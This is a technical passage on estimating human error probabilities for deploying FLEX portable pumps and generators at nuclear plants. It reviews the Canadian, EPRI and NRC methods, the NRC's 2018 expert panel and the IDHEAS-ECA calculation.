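| The crew must work in the wind, and it is below the plant's safety limit | Multiply by 2 again for physical difficulty | Judgement |
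| The crew must work in the wind, and it is above the limit | Set the HEP to 1 | The plant's own safety rules |
| The time margin is at least 100 percent | Multiply by 0.5, because the crew may catch their own mistake | THERP's formula for closely linked errors |
| The margin is at least 200 percent and someone outside the crew can check the work | Multiply by 0.1 | THERP's value for checks of routine work in normal conditions |

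The time margin compares the spare time with the time that installation takes:

$$M = 100 \times \frac{(T_{\text{window}} - T_{\text{delay}}) - (T_{\text{transport}} + T_{\text{install}} + T_{\text{start}})}{T_{\text{install}}}$$

The window is the time from the start of the emergency to the moment when, for example, water must reach the reactor. The delay is the time before the crew can begin work for that reactor, and the last term in the brackets is the time needed to start the equipment once it is connected. A margin of 100 percent leaves enough time to repeat the whole installation.

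Suppose a pump must deliver water within 360 minutes. The crew set out after 120 minutes, tow the pump for 40, connect it in 60 and start it in 20. They have 240 minutes to do 120 minutes of work, a margin of 200 percent, so the analyst can credit both kinds of check and the HEP is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005. If towing takes 41 minutes, the margin falls to 198 percent, the analyst can no longer credit the independent check, and the HEP is 0.05. The extra minute raises the estimated probability of failure tenfold, which can't reflect how people behave.

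Suppose a storm has left branches on the route and where the crew connect the pump. Towing takes 80 minutes and connection 120, the margin drops to 17 percent, and neither check counts. The HEP is 0.1 if the storm has passed and 0.4 if the crew must work in it. The lost time raises the HEP by a factor of 20, and working in the wind raises it by a further factor of 4.

A second reactor on the site can raise the HEP as much as the storm does. The analyst assumes that the crew serve the reactor under study last. If they must first spend 100 minutes towing and connecting a pump for the other reactor, the margin in calm weather is only 33 percent and the HEP is again 0.1. This assumption is pessimistic, since staff would presumably go first to the reactor in most trouble, but it accounts for the competition for staff that hampered the work at Fukushima.

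Putting this much weight on time seems right, given how late almost everything happened there. The credit for checking is harder to defend. It reduces the whole starting value of 0.1, which includes failures in fetching and moving the pump, such as the pump falling off its trailer, that inspecting the hoses can't correct. MacLeod and colleagues acknowledge that the value for the independent check comes from routine work, and rely on the multipliers for stress and difficulty to compensate, but those multipliers don't apply in calm weather. They describe the method as somewhat conservative, meaning that it errs towards high HEPs, which is believable for 0.1 or 0.4 but much less so for 0.005.

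They also leave fatigue out of the tree, reasoning that the feasibility check already covers it. But fatigue is not on their list of things to check, and a pass-or-fail test could not raise the HEP of a crew who are exhausted but still able to work.

### Taking a pump through the EPRI methods

US analysts mostly built up an HEP from a cognitive part and an execution part. For the cognitive part (noticing a problem, understanding it and deciding what to do), EPRI offered two methods. In the Cause-Based Decision Tree Method, the analyst answers questions such as whether the crew can get the reading they need and whether the procedure is clearly worded, and each path through the trees ends in a probability. HCR/ORE (Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiments) uses response times from control-room simulators to estimate the chance that a crew will not respond in time. For the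 execution part, analysts used THERP. According to Presley, Grobbelaar and Gunter, EPRI had been putting these methods into one program, the HRA Calculator, since 2001.

EPRI's 2014 gap analysis tested these tools against the FLEX plans of four reactors and the procedures for 17 tasks. In one task, staff at a pressurised-water reactor connect a portable pump to feed the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor.

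The first difficulty is modelling the decision to use the pump. An analyst needs to know when the cue for that decision comes, but the procedure gives no time. In one step, operators send people, if available, to connect the pump, and in the next they use it "as necessary". The plant had also written the procedure for a loss of command and control, so its entry conditions did not cover the accidents in which a PRA would credit the pump. An analyst can still produce an estimate by treating the instruction as the cue and using the simulator data. But those data come from crews who diagnosed and dealt with a problem inside the control room, whereas a FLEX crew might first have to consult the plant's technical support centre.

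A better procedure would solve part of this problem. EPRI compared two instructions for connecting a generator. Under one, staff connect it once they judge that AC power cannot be recovered. Under the other, they connect it if power has not returned within 60 minutes, a deadline that helps both the crew and the analyst.

Analysts look up each step of the physical work in THERP, but EPRI found that many of the steps are missing from it. The table shows what analysts could use instead.

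| Step | Does THERP have a value? | Stopgap |
|---|---|---|
| Load the pump and tow it | No | Treat errors as negligible, or assume that the pump's own failure rate includes them |
| Clear debris | No | Add time, but no chance of error |
| Connect the hoses | No | Count only the chance that someone omits the step |
| Remove a flange | No | Borrow the value for operating a valve by hand |
| Open valves by hand | Yes, for permanently installed equipment | Use the same value |
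| Start the pump from a touch screen | Not for touch screens | Borrow the value for another type of control |
| Keep adjusting the flow | No | Combine the chance of missing the need with the chance of working the control wrongly |

A portable generator is a little easier to analyze with older methods than a portable pump. THERP includes an error probability for improperly connecting a plug or jumper, and EPRI thought it reasonable to use this for a generator cable, though THERP may not have been developed with such cables in mind.

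Counting only omissions is a weak stopgap for hoses because someone who remembers to connect a hose can still attach it to the wrong inlet or fail to seat the coupling. If hoses are as error-prone as the cables in the German maintenance data, each connection adds about 0.03 to the human error probability (HEP), and an analyst who uses the stopgap could miss most of that increase.

A model can omit the towing of a portable pump. Some analysts assumed that the equipment's failure rate already covered damage during towing. But most of the PRAs that EPRI reviewed took their failure rates from a database of permanently installed pumps and generators, which are not towed. If analysts make that assumption when using these rates, neither the equipment failure rate nor the HEP would include a trailer accident.

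Long procedures, by contrast, tend to inflate the HEP. Connecting this pump takes 30 to 40 steps, and if each of 35 independent steps had a 0.005 chance of an uncorrected error, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.995³⁵, or about 0.16. EPRI considered such totals unrealistically high in many cases, because an analyst can't think of every way a crew might notice and correct a slip. The HEP for the pump therefore leaves out some steps, which makes it too low, and some recoveries, which makes it too high, and an analyst can't tell from the total which error is larger.

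EPRI accepted the existing values for circuit breakers and hand-operated valves, and rough ones for placing a fan or propping a door open. Its high research priorities included transport and installation, the effects of the environment on field work, competition between reactors for staff, cues that depend on judgement, and the timing of the whole response. It deferred work on errors of commission, which it considered a general weakness of PRA, so an analyst using these methods would probably not have modelled the failed pump changeover at Fukushima's unit 3.

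EPRI suggested the Canadian procedure as a temporary substitute for several of the missing steps. MacLeod was also a principal investigator on the gap analysis, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

### Allowing for a damaged site

Julius, Grobbelaar and Kohlhepp (2014) explain in *Advancing Human Reliability Analysis Methods for External Events* that EPRI had already adapted the same methods to earthquakes in 2012. They include FLEX procedures among those an analyst should review and use a FLEX generator as an example of a response to an earthquake.

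The analyst first puts the site into one of four damage states. In the mildest, nothing that the plant needs for operation or safety is damaged. In the third, damage to less important equipment is widespread and some safety equipment may be damaged too, as at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after the 2007 earthquake. In the fourth, the plant has lost so many instruments that the chance of a successful response drops sharply, as at Fukushima Daiichi.

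For a quick estimate, the analyst takes the HEP for the same action in an undamaged plant and multiplies it by between 2 and 50. The multiplier depends on the damage state, where people must work, how much spare time they have, and whether the cue comes before or after staff have surveyed the damage. If there is no earlier HEP to multiply, as may be the case for connecting a portable pump, the analyst chooses a base value, applies the same multipliers and never goes below 0.01. The 0.005 in the calm-weather example above is half that minimum.

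The survey usually takes place within four to eight hours of an earthquake. In EPRI's representative plan, crews connect portable pumps at about six hours, so the analyst must guess whether they will know in time which routes are open.

If the quick estimate is too crude, the analyst goes back to the cognitive methods and THERP, with guidance on choosing values for a damaged plant. For the worst damage, the analyst again applies a minimum HEP, because uncertainty dominates any calculation. Julius and colleagues argue that the same basic factors affect people whether an accident starts inside or outside the plant, so the familiar methods should give "a good first-order approximation". That seems fair for a task like switching off breakers, where darkness and stress make a known job harder. But the hose connection has no known HEP to multiply, so a multiplier doesn't help there.

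The analyst also has to specify the hazard before choosing a damage state. In *Human Reliability Assessment for 'Flex' Equipment*, Reid (2018), of the British operator EDF Energy, observed that it is very difficult to make formal safety claims for such equipment because plants bought it for hazards that are by definition unknown. Analysts have more information when a plant claims the equipment will help with a particular hazard.

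### Industry guidance and the NRC's objections

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, wanted plants to use portable equipment in their dealings with the regulator. In 2015 it put forward white papers, one of which contained a streamlined calculation much like the Canadian one, with the same base HEP of 0.1, time-margin components and argument about average weather.

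NRC licensing staff replied that the 0.1 was "not supported by any analyses or data" (the NRC's *NRR\DRA PRA Licensing Branch Comments on Industry White Papers for Crediting FLEX* (2015)). If the white paper's value had the same origin as the Canadian one, it came from the NRC's own guidance, but only as a screening value, which is not a substitute for the estimate a proper analysis would give.

The NRC also rejected the argument about the weather for external hazards, because a plant is most likely to need its portable pumps during or just after a storm or flood. NEI doubled the HEP for adverse conditions, but the NRC pointed out that those conditions might make the work take longer than the time available, in which case the HEP should be 1. This objection applies less to the Canadian procedure, because the analyst also doubles the times and can find that there is no longer enough time for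 the work.

Two more objections apply to both methods. A single HEP for deployment can lump several actions together, and a mistake in one may make a mistake in the next more likely. The NRC also could not tell whether NEI had counted damage to a pump in transit as an equipment failure or a human error.

The staff thought that the simple method, which uses a single, arguably conservative value, might be adequate for judging the seriousness of an inspection finding or deciding whether to let a plant depart briefly from its licence conditions. For a permanent change to the licensing basis, they wanted a full HRA that met the national PRA standard.

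The Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance, NEI 16-06, uses decision trees for the cognitive part of an action and THERP for execution. FLEX actions are therefore analyzed in the same way as other actions in the PRA, but the analyst still has to find an error probability for handling the hose. *Operational Guidance to Improve Industry Benefit of Alternate Equipment and Strategies* (Loesch, Sallade and Robertson, 2022) still directed plants to NEI 16-06 for credit in a PRA.

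EPRI meanwhile worked on examples for analysts to follow. In *Modeling of Portable Mitigation Equipment in PRA*, a talk to the NRC and NEI, Presley (2017) judged adaptation "adequate for many needs" and called for more research on the harder cases. The easiest task on her scale was starting equipment that staff had already positioned, before any core damage, and the hardest was coordinated work on a badly damaged site after core damage. She planned a workshop for early 2018 with worked examples, including deploying and starting a pump in hazards of different severity and declaring an ELAP under procedures that left more or less to judgement.

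The workshop was also meant to discuss how to justify borrowed THERP values. Where more research could settle a question, analysts would use consensus values in the meantime. This would at least keep analysts at different plants from assigning very different HEPs to the same hose connection, though agreement would not be evidence that the values were accurate. For some tasks, nobody knew how people could fail or how often they did. Presley's example was building a sandbag wall.

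EPRI published its FLEX guidance, with examples, in November 2018. The NRC later drew on the guidance's descriptions of the work for scenarios in its own FLEX analyses, although it wanted a different way of calculating HEPs.

Plant staff have since pressed for lower error probabilities from the older methods. *Benefits and Lessons Learned from PRA/Operations Interface at Nuclear Power Plants* (LaBarge, Ritter and Dolan, 2022) reports on a 2021 workshop on HRA in general, where operators and analysts went through EPRI's decision trees and THERP. The workshop's advice was to assume, in most cases, that instruments are accurate, communication is formal and procedures are clearly worded. Operators also thought THERP exaggerated how much one error raises the chance of the next.

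These may be good assumptions for a control room with long-established emergency procedures. LaBarge and colleagues make exceptions for hazards that could damage instruments and for new procedures that staff have rarely used in the field. A FLEX crew could face both after an earthquake. The operators' opinion about linked errors is useful, but it doesn't measure how often such errors occur.

### Is a borrowed value good enough?

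The best reason to adapt older methods is to keep the risks in a PRA comparable. If an analyst used one method for a portable pump and another for an installed one, a difference between the two HEPs might come from the methods rather than the pumps. EPRI chose not to use more flexible techniques, which could in theory handle almost any action, because they depend heavily on expert judgement and take a lot of staff time. Familiar methods are also easier for reviewers to check, and trying to apply them exposed vague instructions that plants could fix.

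A precise human error probability (HEP) may not matter much. For a representative boiling-water reactor, EPRI calculated that FLEX cut the frequency of core damage after an extended loss of AC power (ELAP) by a factor of 2.5 to 6, depending on the assumptions. The results changed little with the HEPs until these reached about 0.5. If the true HEP for connecting a pump is 0.05 and the analyst has used 0.005, the conclusion may hardly change.

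That is reassuring for calm weather and an undamaged site. But the Canadian procedure already gives an error probability of 0.4 for a crew short of time in high wind, which is close to the level at which EPRI's results began to depend on that probability. The borrowed values are therefore least reliable in the conditions for which plants bought the equipment.

The NRC remained unconvinced that adaptation was enough. It has since said that many conventional HRA methods lack the data to support applications such as FLEX. In September 2018, Kichline, Xing and colleagues reported in *Use of Expert Judgment to Support Human Reliability Analysis* that NRC staff were seeking human error probabilities for FLEX actions from a panel of experts.

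## The US regulator's expert panel of 2018

The NRC turned to experts because it had almost no data on how often crews make mistakes with portable equipment. Nobody systematically recorded these mistakes, and plants practised with the equipment so rarely that collecting enough results would have taken years. Xing and colleagues, who ran the project, chose expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from people who know a subject well. They wanted values for checking IDHEAS-ECA, an HRA method the NRC was developing for FLEX and other actions.

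Three of the six experts worked for the NRC and three came from industry. They included current and former control-room operators, risk analysts and an engineer who had attended 50 on-site audits of FLEX plans. One of the industry members was a consultant who had helped NRC staff with such audits, so the panel was a little less balanced than the even split suggests. No crew had yet relied on FLEX in a real emergency, so the experts had no such case to draw on.

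The experts received data on human error from nuclear plants and other industries, held five teleconferences and met for one workshop. For each task, they gave a best case, a central estimate and a worst case for the human error probability (HEP), defined as the 1st, 50th and 99th percentiles. They defended their figures to the other experts and could revise them afterwards, but they did not have to agree. For each task, the project team then averaged the six experts' best cases, central estimates and worst cases separately.

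### A blackout in fair weather and a blackout in a flood

The fair-weather scenario is the slow kind of blackout, in which one emergency diesel is out for maintenance and the other eventually stops. While the second diesel is still running, debris such as seaweed or jellyfish also blocks the water intake, so staff want a portable pump as well as a portable generator.

In the flood scenario, both diesels have failed from the start. It is dark, cold and windy, some routes are under one to three feet of water, and nobody will relieve the crew for 8 to 12 hours. Both scenarios have a single reactor and batteries that last four hours. The crew must fetch the equipment from outside the plant's fence, no second person checks the work, and staff train on FLEX only every few years.

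The experts assumed there was enough time for every action, because the IDHEAS methods calculate the chance of running out of time separately. Their values therefore mostly cover mistakes in understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating. An analyst who used these values alone would leave out the kind of delay that did so much harm at Fukushima. The declaration of an ELAP is an exception, since the experts counted a crew that had not declared one within an hour as having failed.

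They also assumed ordinary levels of fatigue. Xing and colleagues found fatigue too difficult to assess, but acknowledge that staff in a real accident would be much more tired. The same performance-influencing factor covered stress, so stress was formally assumed to be ordinary too, but several experts cited high or extreme stress as a reason for their estimates.

The table shows the averaged central estimates, with the averaged 1st and 99th percentiles in brackets.

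| Action | Task | Fair weather | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable generator | Decide to use it | 0.052 (0.016–0.10) | Part of declaring an ELAP |
| | Transport it | 0.057 (0.023–0.27) | 0.14 (0.038–0.52) |
| | Connect and start it | 0.088 (0.027–0.31) | 0.16 (0.043–0.41) |
| | Operate it | 0.052 (0.024–0.22) | 0.12 (0.036–0.44) |
| Portable pump | Decide to use it | 0.055 (0.034–0.10) | Part of declaring an ELAP |
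| | Transport it | 0.058 (0.016–0.33) | 0.12 (0.023–0.47) |
| | Connect it | 0.078 (0.019–0.27) | 0.13 (0.036–0.45) |
| | Start and operate it | 0.050 (0.017–0.21) | 0.14 (0.043–0.44) |
| Refilling a water tank | Decide to use another source | 0.057 (0.034–0.11) | 0.06 (0.03–0.09) |
| | Refill the tank | 0.046 (0.010–0.28) | 0.14 (0.072–0.36) |
| ELAP | Declare it within an hour | 0.31 (0.046–0.66) | 0.19 (0.089–0.35) |
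| Load shedding | Open 18 breakers | 0.063 (0.011–0.22) | 0.08 (0.025–0.31) |

Most of the outdoor work has an HEP two to three times as high in the flood. The experts described several ways it might go wrong. A trailer might not fit the truck's hitch. Before connecting a generator, staff have to open many breakers, and if they miss some, the generator will trip. They may have to carry heavy hoses up several flights of stairs, and there may be no gauge to show that the water is reaching the right place. One expert said that a crew testing a pump had taken hours to get it running.

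The values for operating the equipment do not include refuelling, which the panel thought would raise the HEP by a factor of two to four. Refuelling delayed the fire engines at Fukushima's unit 2.

Load shedding depends least on the weather because the breakers are indoors. Its estimate is also the easiest to compare with data. At the German maintenance workers' rate of one error in 490 breaker operations, the chance of at least one error in 18 independent operations is about 0.036. The panel estimated 0.063 for people working under stress and without special labels, which is less than twice as high and looks reasonable.

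However, missing even one of the 18 breakers counts as failure. One expert objected that a worker who opened 17 would have shed most of the load. Some plants have more than 70 breakers to open, so the HEP there would be considerably higher under the same rule.

The panel declined to estimate the HEP for two further actions: restoring equipment if the grid came back after load shedding, and clearing debris in the flood. For both, the experts proposed treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which amounts to saying that they did not know the probability.

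### Why a flood might make the decision easier

The plant in these scenarios should declare an extended loss of AC power (ELAP) if power has not returned within an hour and nobody expects it back within four. The second condition is hard to apply in fair weather, because the crew may not know why the diesel stopped or what has happened to the grid, and the site outside looks normal. The experts thought the person in charge would probably wait most of the hour, hoping for power or better information.

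Waiting is tempting because the declaration has drawbacks. Deep load shedding can cut the DC power that staff need to restart a diesel, and it switches off equipment such as lubricating-oil pumps, which may ruin some machinery. Crews would also be replacing familiar installed equipment with portable equipment they hardly know. And they would be using FLEX when there was no external disaster, although they had learned to use it for one.

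In a flood, someone can open a door and see how bad things are. The crew may have less information about the diesels, but the experts thought this could make it easier to decide in time, because the crew would have less reason to expect power to return. They noted that a timely decision would not necessarily be the right one.

The panel compared the decision to declare an ELAP with "feed and bleed", an emergency way of cooling a reactor that operators were once reluctant to use. Feed and bleed now has clear criteria and a long history of training, and the experts thought crews were more likely to fail to declare an ELAP than to fail to start feed and bleed. They also recalled a fire at one plant, where crews said afterwards they would not have abandoned the control room unless they physically could not stay, although they knew they should. All crews declare an ELAP in time on the simulator,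 but the panel did not take this as proof that they would in a real blackout.

These reasons are plausible, but the difference between 0.31 and 0.19 comes partly from an arithmetical error. The six experts' central estimates for the flood were 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.29. The published 0.19 is the average without the 0.8. Xing and colleagues say they treated no estimate as an outlier, and the geometric mean they give for the same estimates is correct only if the 0.8 is included, so the omission was probably a mistake.

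With the correct average, the HEP is 0.31 in fair weather and 0.29 in the flood. Four of the six experts thought crews were more likely to fail in fair weather, and the medians still differ, at about 0.28 in fair weather and 0.18 in the flood. The other two experts thought the flood was worse. One of them expected damage reports and evacuations to overwhelm the crew, with messages coming through at least four channels. The panel's example of a misunderstanding was "they are getting there in an hour", which a listener could take to mean the job would be finished by then.

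### The chance that the whole strategy fails

Xing and colleagues count the strategy as a failure if staff fail at any of four actions: declaring an ELAP, shedding loads, using the generator or using the pump. The team asked the experts directly how likely the strategy was to fail in a real event. The answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 and averaged 0.51. As a check, the team combined the estimates for the four actions and got 0.55, which it considered close.

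They give no formula for the 0.55, and do not say which tasks or which scenario went into it. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

where each *p* is the HEP for one task. For the flood, the eight central estimates give 0.69, or 0.73 with the corrected value for the ELAP. For fair weather they give 0.57. That leaves out the separate decisions to use the generator and the pump, since declaring an ELAP already implies them. The fair-weather result is near 0.55 but does not match it.

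Even 0.57 is probably too low for a fair-weather ELAP. The experts estimated the HEPs for the pump and the generator with one diesel still running, and thought that losing that diesel would make the HEPs two to five times as high. If this applies to both machines, the overall figure rises to between 0.72 and 0.94.

The flood figure also omits debris removal, without which the crew may be unable to move the equipment. The panel estimated the chance of failure in this step as "anything from 0 to 1", which has an average of 0.5. Including that average would raise the chance of failure in the flood from 0.69 to 0.84.

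The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a crew that is confused or badly led will tend to fail at several tasks. When failures occur together, the overall chance of failure is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case it would equal the highest single HEP, which is 0.19 in the published flood values. If failures hardly ever coincided, it could be as high as 1. Almost any direct estimate from the experts would have been compatible with their task values, so the agreement between 0.51 and 0.55 is weak evidence for either figure.

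The experts' individual answers agree less well. Applying the formula to each expert's flood estimates gives an overall chance of failure of 0.41, 0.52, 0.74, 0.85, 0.89 and 0.89, but no expert put it above 0.6. One expert put the chance of failing to declare an ELAP in the flood at 0.8. Since the strategy fails without a declaration, that expert's overall figure should have been at least 0.8, whether or not the tasks are independent. The experts may have had fair weather in mind when they answered the overall question, or they may have underestimated how quickly moderate chances of failure add up over eight tasks.

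If the strategy fails half the time and each failure leads to core damage, having it can at most halve the frequency of core damage in these blackouts. EPRI had earlier calculated a reduction by a factor of 2.5 to 6. The panel's figures may be too pessimistic for this purpose, because missing a breaker or starting a pump incorrectly does not necessarily damage the core, and a crew might have time to correct the mistake. The experts argued that the reduction in core damage frequency was the wrong measure of FLEX. They saw FLEX as an extra layer of defence that people would use in an extreme situation however poor the odds.

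### Rare training, unfamiliar events and idle equipment

The experts gave infrequent training as one of the main reasons for their high estimates. Staff trained on FLEX every two to four years, and some proposals would have extended the interval to six or eight. One view on the panel was that proficiency would fall steeply after four years, especially with large machines. Training did not always include handling the equipment. At one plant it had taken half a day to start the pumps, and the panel noted that the staff might still count as adequately trained. Plants had also used freshly trained "A teams" to show that their plans worked, and those results are a poor guide to how the staff on shift several years later would perform.

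A second concern was that staff would face an event unlike any they had experienced, although one expert wanted to drop unfamiliarity as a separate factor. The experts also worried that the portable equipment, which the NRC required plants to maintain, might sit unused for years while parts aged and plants revised the instructions staff had learned. The panel therefore liked the idea of using it in less serious events, where staff would get practice and discover what no longer worked.

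Some of these reasons were already in the scenarios, so when the experts explain a high HEP by poor training, they are partly repeating an assumption in the scenario. The project team had drafted the scenarios with ratings for each performance-influencing factor, and the experts then refined them. The ratings included moderately poor training and a highly unfamiliar situation. Xing (2018), in *Use of "data" to inform expert judgment of HEPs of Ex-CR actions*, a talk to an NRC workshop, listed similar conditions for FLEX work in general, such as vague procedures, rare training and staff who might not be operators. The experts, some of whom had seen many plants, agreed that this was a fair description of US plants in 2018.

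FLEX was outside the Systematic Approach to Training, the formal programme that covers operators' regular duties. Some experts thought that FLEX actions should get no credit in a PRA until the programme covered them. Others said that adding them to the programme would cut their HEPs by about a factor of ten. If every central estimate fell that much, the chance of overall failure would drop from 0.69 to about 0.10 in the flood and from 0.57 to about 0.07 in fair weather. A second NRC study, done in 2019 after plants had improved their programmes, produced lower values.

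A tenfold reduction is easier to believe for connecting a cable than for declaring an ELAP. Practice helps people remember which connector goes where. The ELAP decision is difficult because the crew lack information, but the panel pointed out that instructors have to give trainees enough information to complete the exercise. Crews who always declare in time on the simulator may therefore have had little practice at deciding without enough information.

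Xing and colleagues also wanted to know how much each condition alone raises the HEP, which a method with multipliers requires. Only two experts supplied any figures, and those were limited. The panel objected that one bad condition rarely occurs among otherwise good ones in practice, so they had no experience to judge from. They said the answer should come from research. The project plan had included a warning about this problem. The objection applies equally to SPAR-H, because setting its multipliers requires knowing the effect of each condition separately.

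### Weaknesses in the estimates

Two of the six experts started from SPAR-H's nominal human error probabilities and adjusted them for the scenario, although the NRC had commissioned the panel because methods like SPAR-H could not handle these actions. If IDHEAS-ECA gives results close to the panel's, some of that agreement may be with SPAR-H's values rather than with the experts' own judgment.

Experts using SPAR-H differed even in how they read the scenario. One thought there was barely enough time in fair weather, although the panel had assumed that time was adequate. Another SPAR-H analysis lowered the HEP because the running diesel gave the crew plenty of time. The description of the weather also caused confusion. The scenario specified a sunny day with no adverse weather, but its list of conditions mentioned possible cold and moderately strong winds, which were among the reasons given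 for raising the HEP for moving the generator.

The small differences between tasks in the table mean very little. One expert gave 0.01 for every generator and pump task in fair weather and 0.17 for every physical one in the flood. Another admitted lacking the experience to distinguish connecting a pump from transporting it, and used the same figures for both in fair weather.

According to Xing and colleagues, the experts' estimates for the same action differ by up to a factor of ten. Many differ by more:

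| Task | Lowest central estimate | Highest central estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the generator in the flood | 0.01 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Declare an ELAP in the flood | 0.01 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Decide to use the pump in fair weather | 0.001 | 0.22 | 220 |

Some of this spread comes from differences between plants. The expert who gave 0.01 for connecting the generator in the flood assumed that it was indoors, where the flood would make no difference. Another, who gave 0.3, imagined wind and rain and people propping doors open. For the pump, the first expert said that an unprotected location would make the HEP ten times higher, so the two may have disagreed more about the buildings than about how people would perform. An analyst studying a particular plant can find out where the connections are. The average of 0.16 for the generator combines both cases, so it may not suit either kind of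 plant.

The wide spread also matters for how the team combined the estimates, because the highest values dominate an ordinary average. The average for deciding to use the generator is 0.052, and more than half of that comes from one expert's estimate of 0.17. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same way in either direction, is 0.023. Xing and colleagues preferred the ordinary average partly because they thought most estimates lay within a factor of ten of one another. Another of their reasons still holds. Earlier research had found that geometric means work badly when experts are poorly calibrated, and nobody could calibrate experts on actions that had no track record.

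A more serious problem, which the team calls a "fundamental flaw", is that the experts gave three points for each HEP but not the shape of the distribution between them. They did not think they had enough experience with FLEX to judge the shape. A PRA needs the whole distribution, and usually its mean.

One expert's figures for moving the generator in fair weather, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, are compatible with means that differ by a factor of three, depending on the shape of the distribution. The team used the central 0.05 as the mean, since the experts said that they did not distinguish between the mean and the central estimate. If the distribution is lognormal, which fits the three points exactly, the mean is about 0.08. If half the values are instead spread evenly between 0.005 and 0.05 and half between 0.05 and 0.5, the mean is about 0.15.

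Averaging the percentiles separately also makes the panel look more certain than it was. The published 99th percentile for failing to declare an ELAP in the flood is 0.35, which implies only a 1% chance of a higher value. But one of the six experts gave a central estimate of 0.5 and another gave 0.8, so each thought the HEP had an even chance of being at least that high. If all six experts count equally, there is at least a one-in-six chance that the HEP is 0.5 or more. Similarly, the published 1st percentile is 0.089, although one expert thought the HEP was as likely to be below 0.01 as above it.

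The project team was open about other shortcuts. A two-hour teleconference replaced the workshop at which the experts should have gone through the data. The team did no proper trial run and did not make the experts say which data they had used, and the two peer reviewers never wrote a final assessment. Even so, in *Utilization of Expert Judgment to Support Human Reliability Analysis*, Xing (2019) recommended releasing early papers on the results because they were useful for the NRC's licensing reviews. The full account, published in December 2020, limits the HEPs to the actions and scenarios the panel considered and presents them as benchmarks for IDHEAS-ECA.

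## How the IDHEAS-ECA method calculates an error probability

IDHEAS-ECA, the method that the panel's figures were meant to check, originated in a 2006 request from the NRC's commissioners for either a single HRA model or guidance on when to use each model. Chang, Xing and DeJesus Segarra write in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* that SPAR-H can lack the detail an analyst needs for a real incident. The analyst may then have to choose between a rating that is too optimistic and one that is too pessimistic, and the choice can change the regulator's decision. Studies that compared HRA methods with simulator results, and then the Fukushima accident, led the NRC staff to develop a new method.

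The NRC report *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021) describes a general methodology from which methods for particular uses can be built. IDHEAS-ECA is one of those methods. ECA stands for event and condition assessment, the NRC's work of judging how much a particular fault or incident raised a plant's risk. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), also known as NUREG-2256, describes the current version of the method.

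### From a scenario to five ways of failing

The analyst first writes the scenario as a story, with a timeline of what the plant does and what the staff see and do. The story should cover the surroundings, the plant's systems, the people and the task, including anything that might distract the crew.

Next the analyst defines the human failure event, including the time the crew needs and the time available. The time available runs from when the operators acknowledge the cue until the action would no longer help, so a late warning shortens it.

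The analyst then identifies the critical tasks, which the crew must complete for the action to succeed. The NRC advises starting with the entire action as a single critical task and splitting it only where conditions differ between its parts.

Each critical task needs one or more of five mental or social functions, and the analyst picks the ones that could fail. The table illustrates the five functions with events at Fukushima, and its last column gives the lowest HEP that the method allows for each.

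| Function | Example | Lowest HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Reading two pressure gauges at unit 2 | 0.0001 |
| Understanding | Working out from the two pressures that the pump was running | 0.001 |
| Decision making | Giving priority to venting unit 1 | 0.001 |
| Action execution | Turning a vent valve by hand | 0.0001 |
| Teamwork between groups | Making sure the response centre knew that unit 3's operators were about to stop a pump | 0.001 |

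For every function except detection, the analyst assumes that the earlier functions succeeded. A failure of decision making, for example, means that the crew understood the situation correctly but made the wrong decision. Teamwork covers only interactions between separate groups, such as the control room and a field crew. The analyst counts conversations within the control room under the other four functions. Failures between groups caused much of the trouble at Fukushima, but older methods did not explicitly account for them.

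### Computing the cognitive part

The HEP has two parts. *Pc* is the chance that the crew make a mistake even though they have enough time, and *Pt* is the chance that time runs out.

To find *Pc*, the analyst goes through 20 performance-influencing factors. Each has a list of attributes, which are specific problems such as "procedure lacks details". Good conditions lower *Pc* only by letting the analyst leave out a problem or rate it as milder.

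Three of the factors set the base HEP: how familiar the scenario is, how available and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. If *P*<sub>SF</sub>, *P*<sub>INF</sub> and *P*<sub>TC</sub> are the values for these three, the base is

$$P_{\text{base}} = 1-(1-P_{\text{SF}})(1-P_{\text{INF}})(1-P_{\text{TC}})$$

If none of the three presents a problem, the analyst uses the lowest HEP from the table above.

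The other 17 factors have weights. A weight is the error rate with the problem present divided by the rate without it, so a weight of 2 means twice as many errors. For each function that could fail, the analyst calculates

$$P_{\text{function}} = \frac{P_{\text{base}}\,[\,1+(w_1-1)+(w_2-1)+\cdots+(w_n-1)\,]}{R_e}$$

where the *w*s are the weights and *R*<sub>e</sub> is a credit for catching the mistake, normally 1. *Pc* is then the chance that at least one function fails in at least one critical task:

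$$P_c = 1-(1-P_{\text{function 1}})(1-P_{\text{function 2}})\cdots$$

Suppose a supervisor must decide whether to stop a pump. The decision depends on a gauge that everyone knows may be wrong, and the wording of the procedure leaves room for judgement. Everything else is ordinary. The NRC rates such information as moderately unreliable, with a base HEP of 0.05 for decision making. The need for judgement has a weight of 1.6. There is one critical task and one function, so

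$$P_c = 0.05 \times 1.6 = 0.08$$

If the crew must also work out what the doubtful reading means, the understanding function can fail too. The tables have the same two values for it, so *Pc* becomes 1 − 0.92², or about 0.15.

Other ratings change the result for the decision a great deal:

| Conditions | Base | Combined weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| The scenario is also unfamiliar | 0.145 | 1.6 | 0.23 |
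| The gauge is misleading, and nobody has reason to doubt it | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| As in the first row, but the task is outside the plant's formal training programme | 0.05 | 10.6 | 0.53 |
| The procedure does not fit the situation | 0.05 | 17 | 0.85 |
| The procedure does not fit, and the task is outside the training programme | 0.05 | 26 | 1.30 |

The third row improves on HORAAM, which gives a missing reading the same rating as a false one. IDHEAS-ECA assigns a base error probability of 0.2 when information is largely missing and 0.3 when it is misleading.

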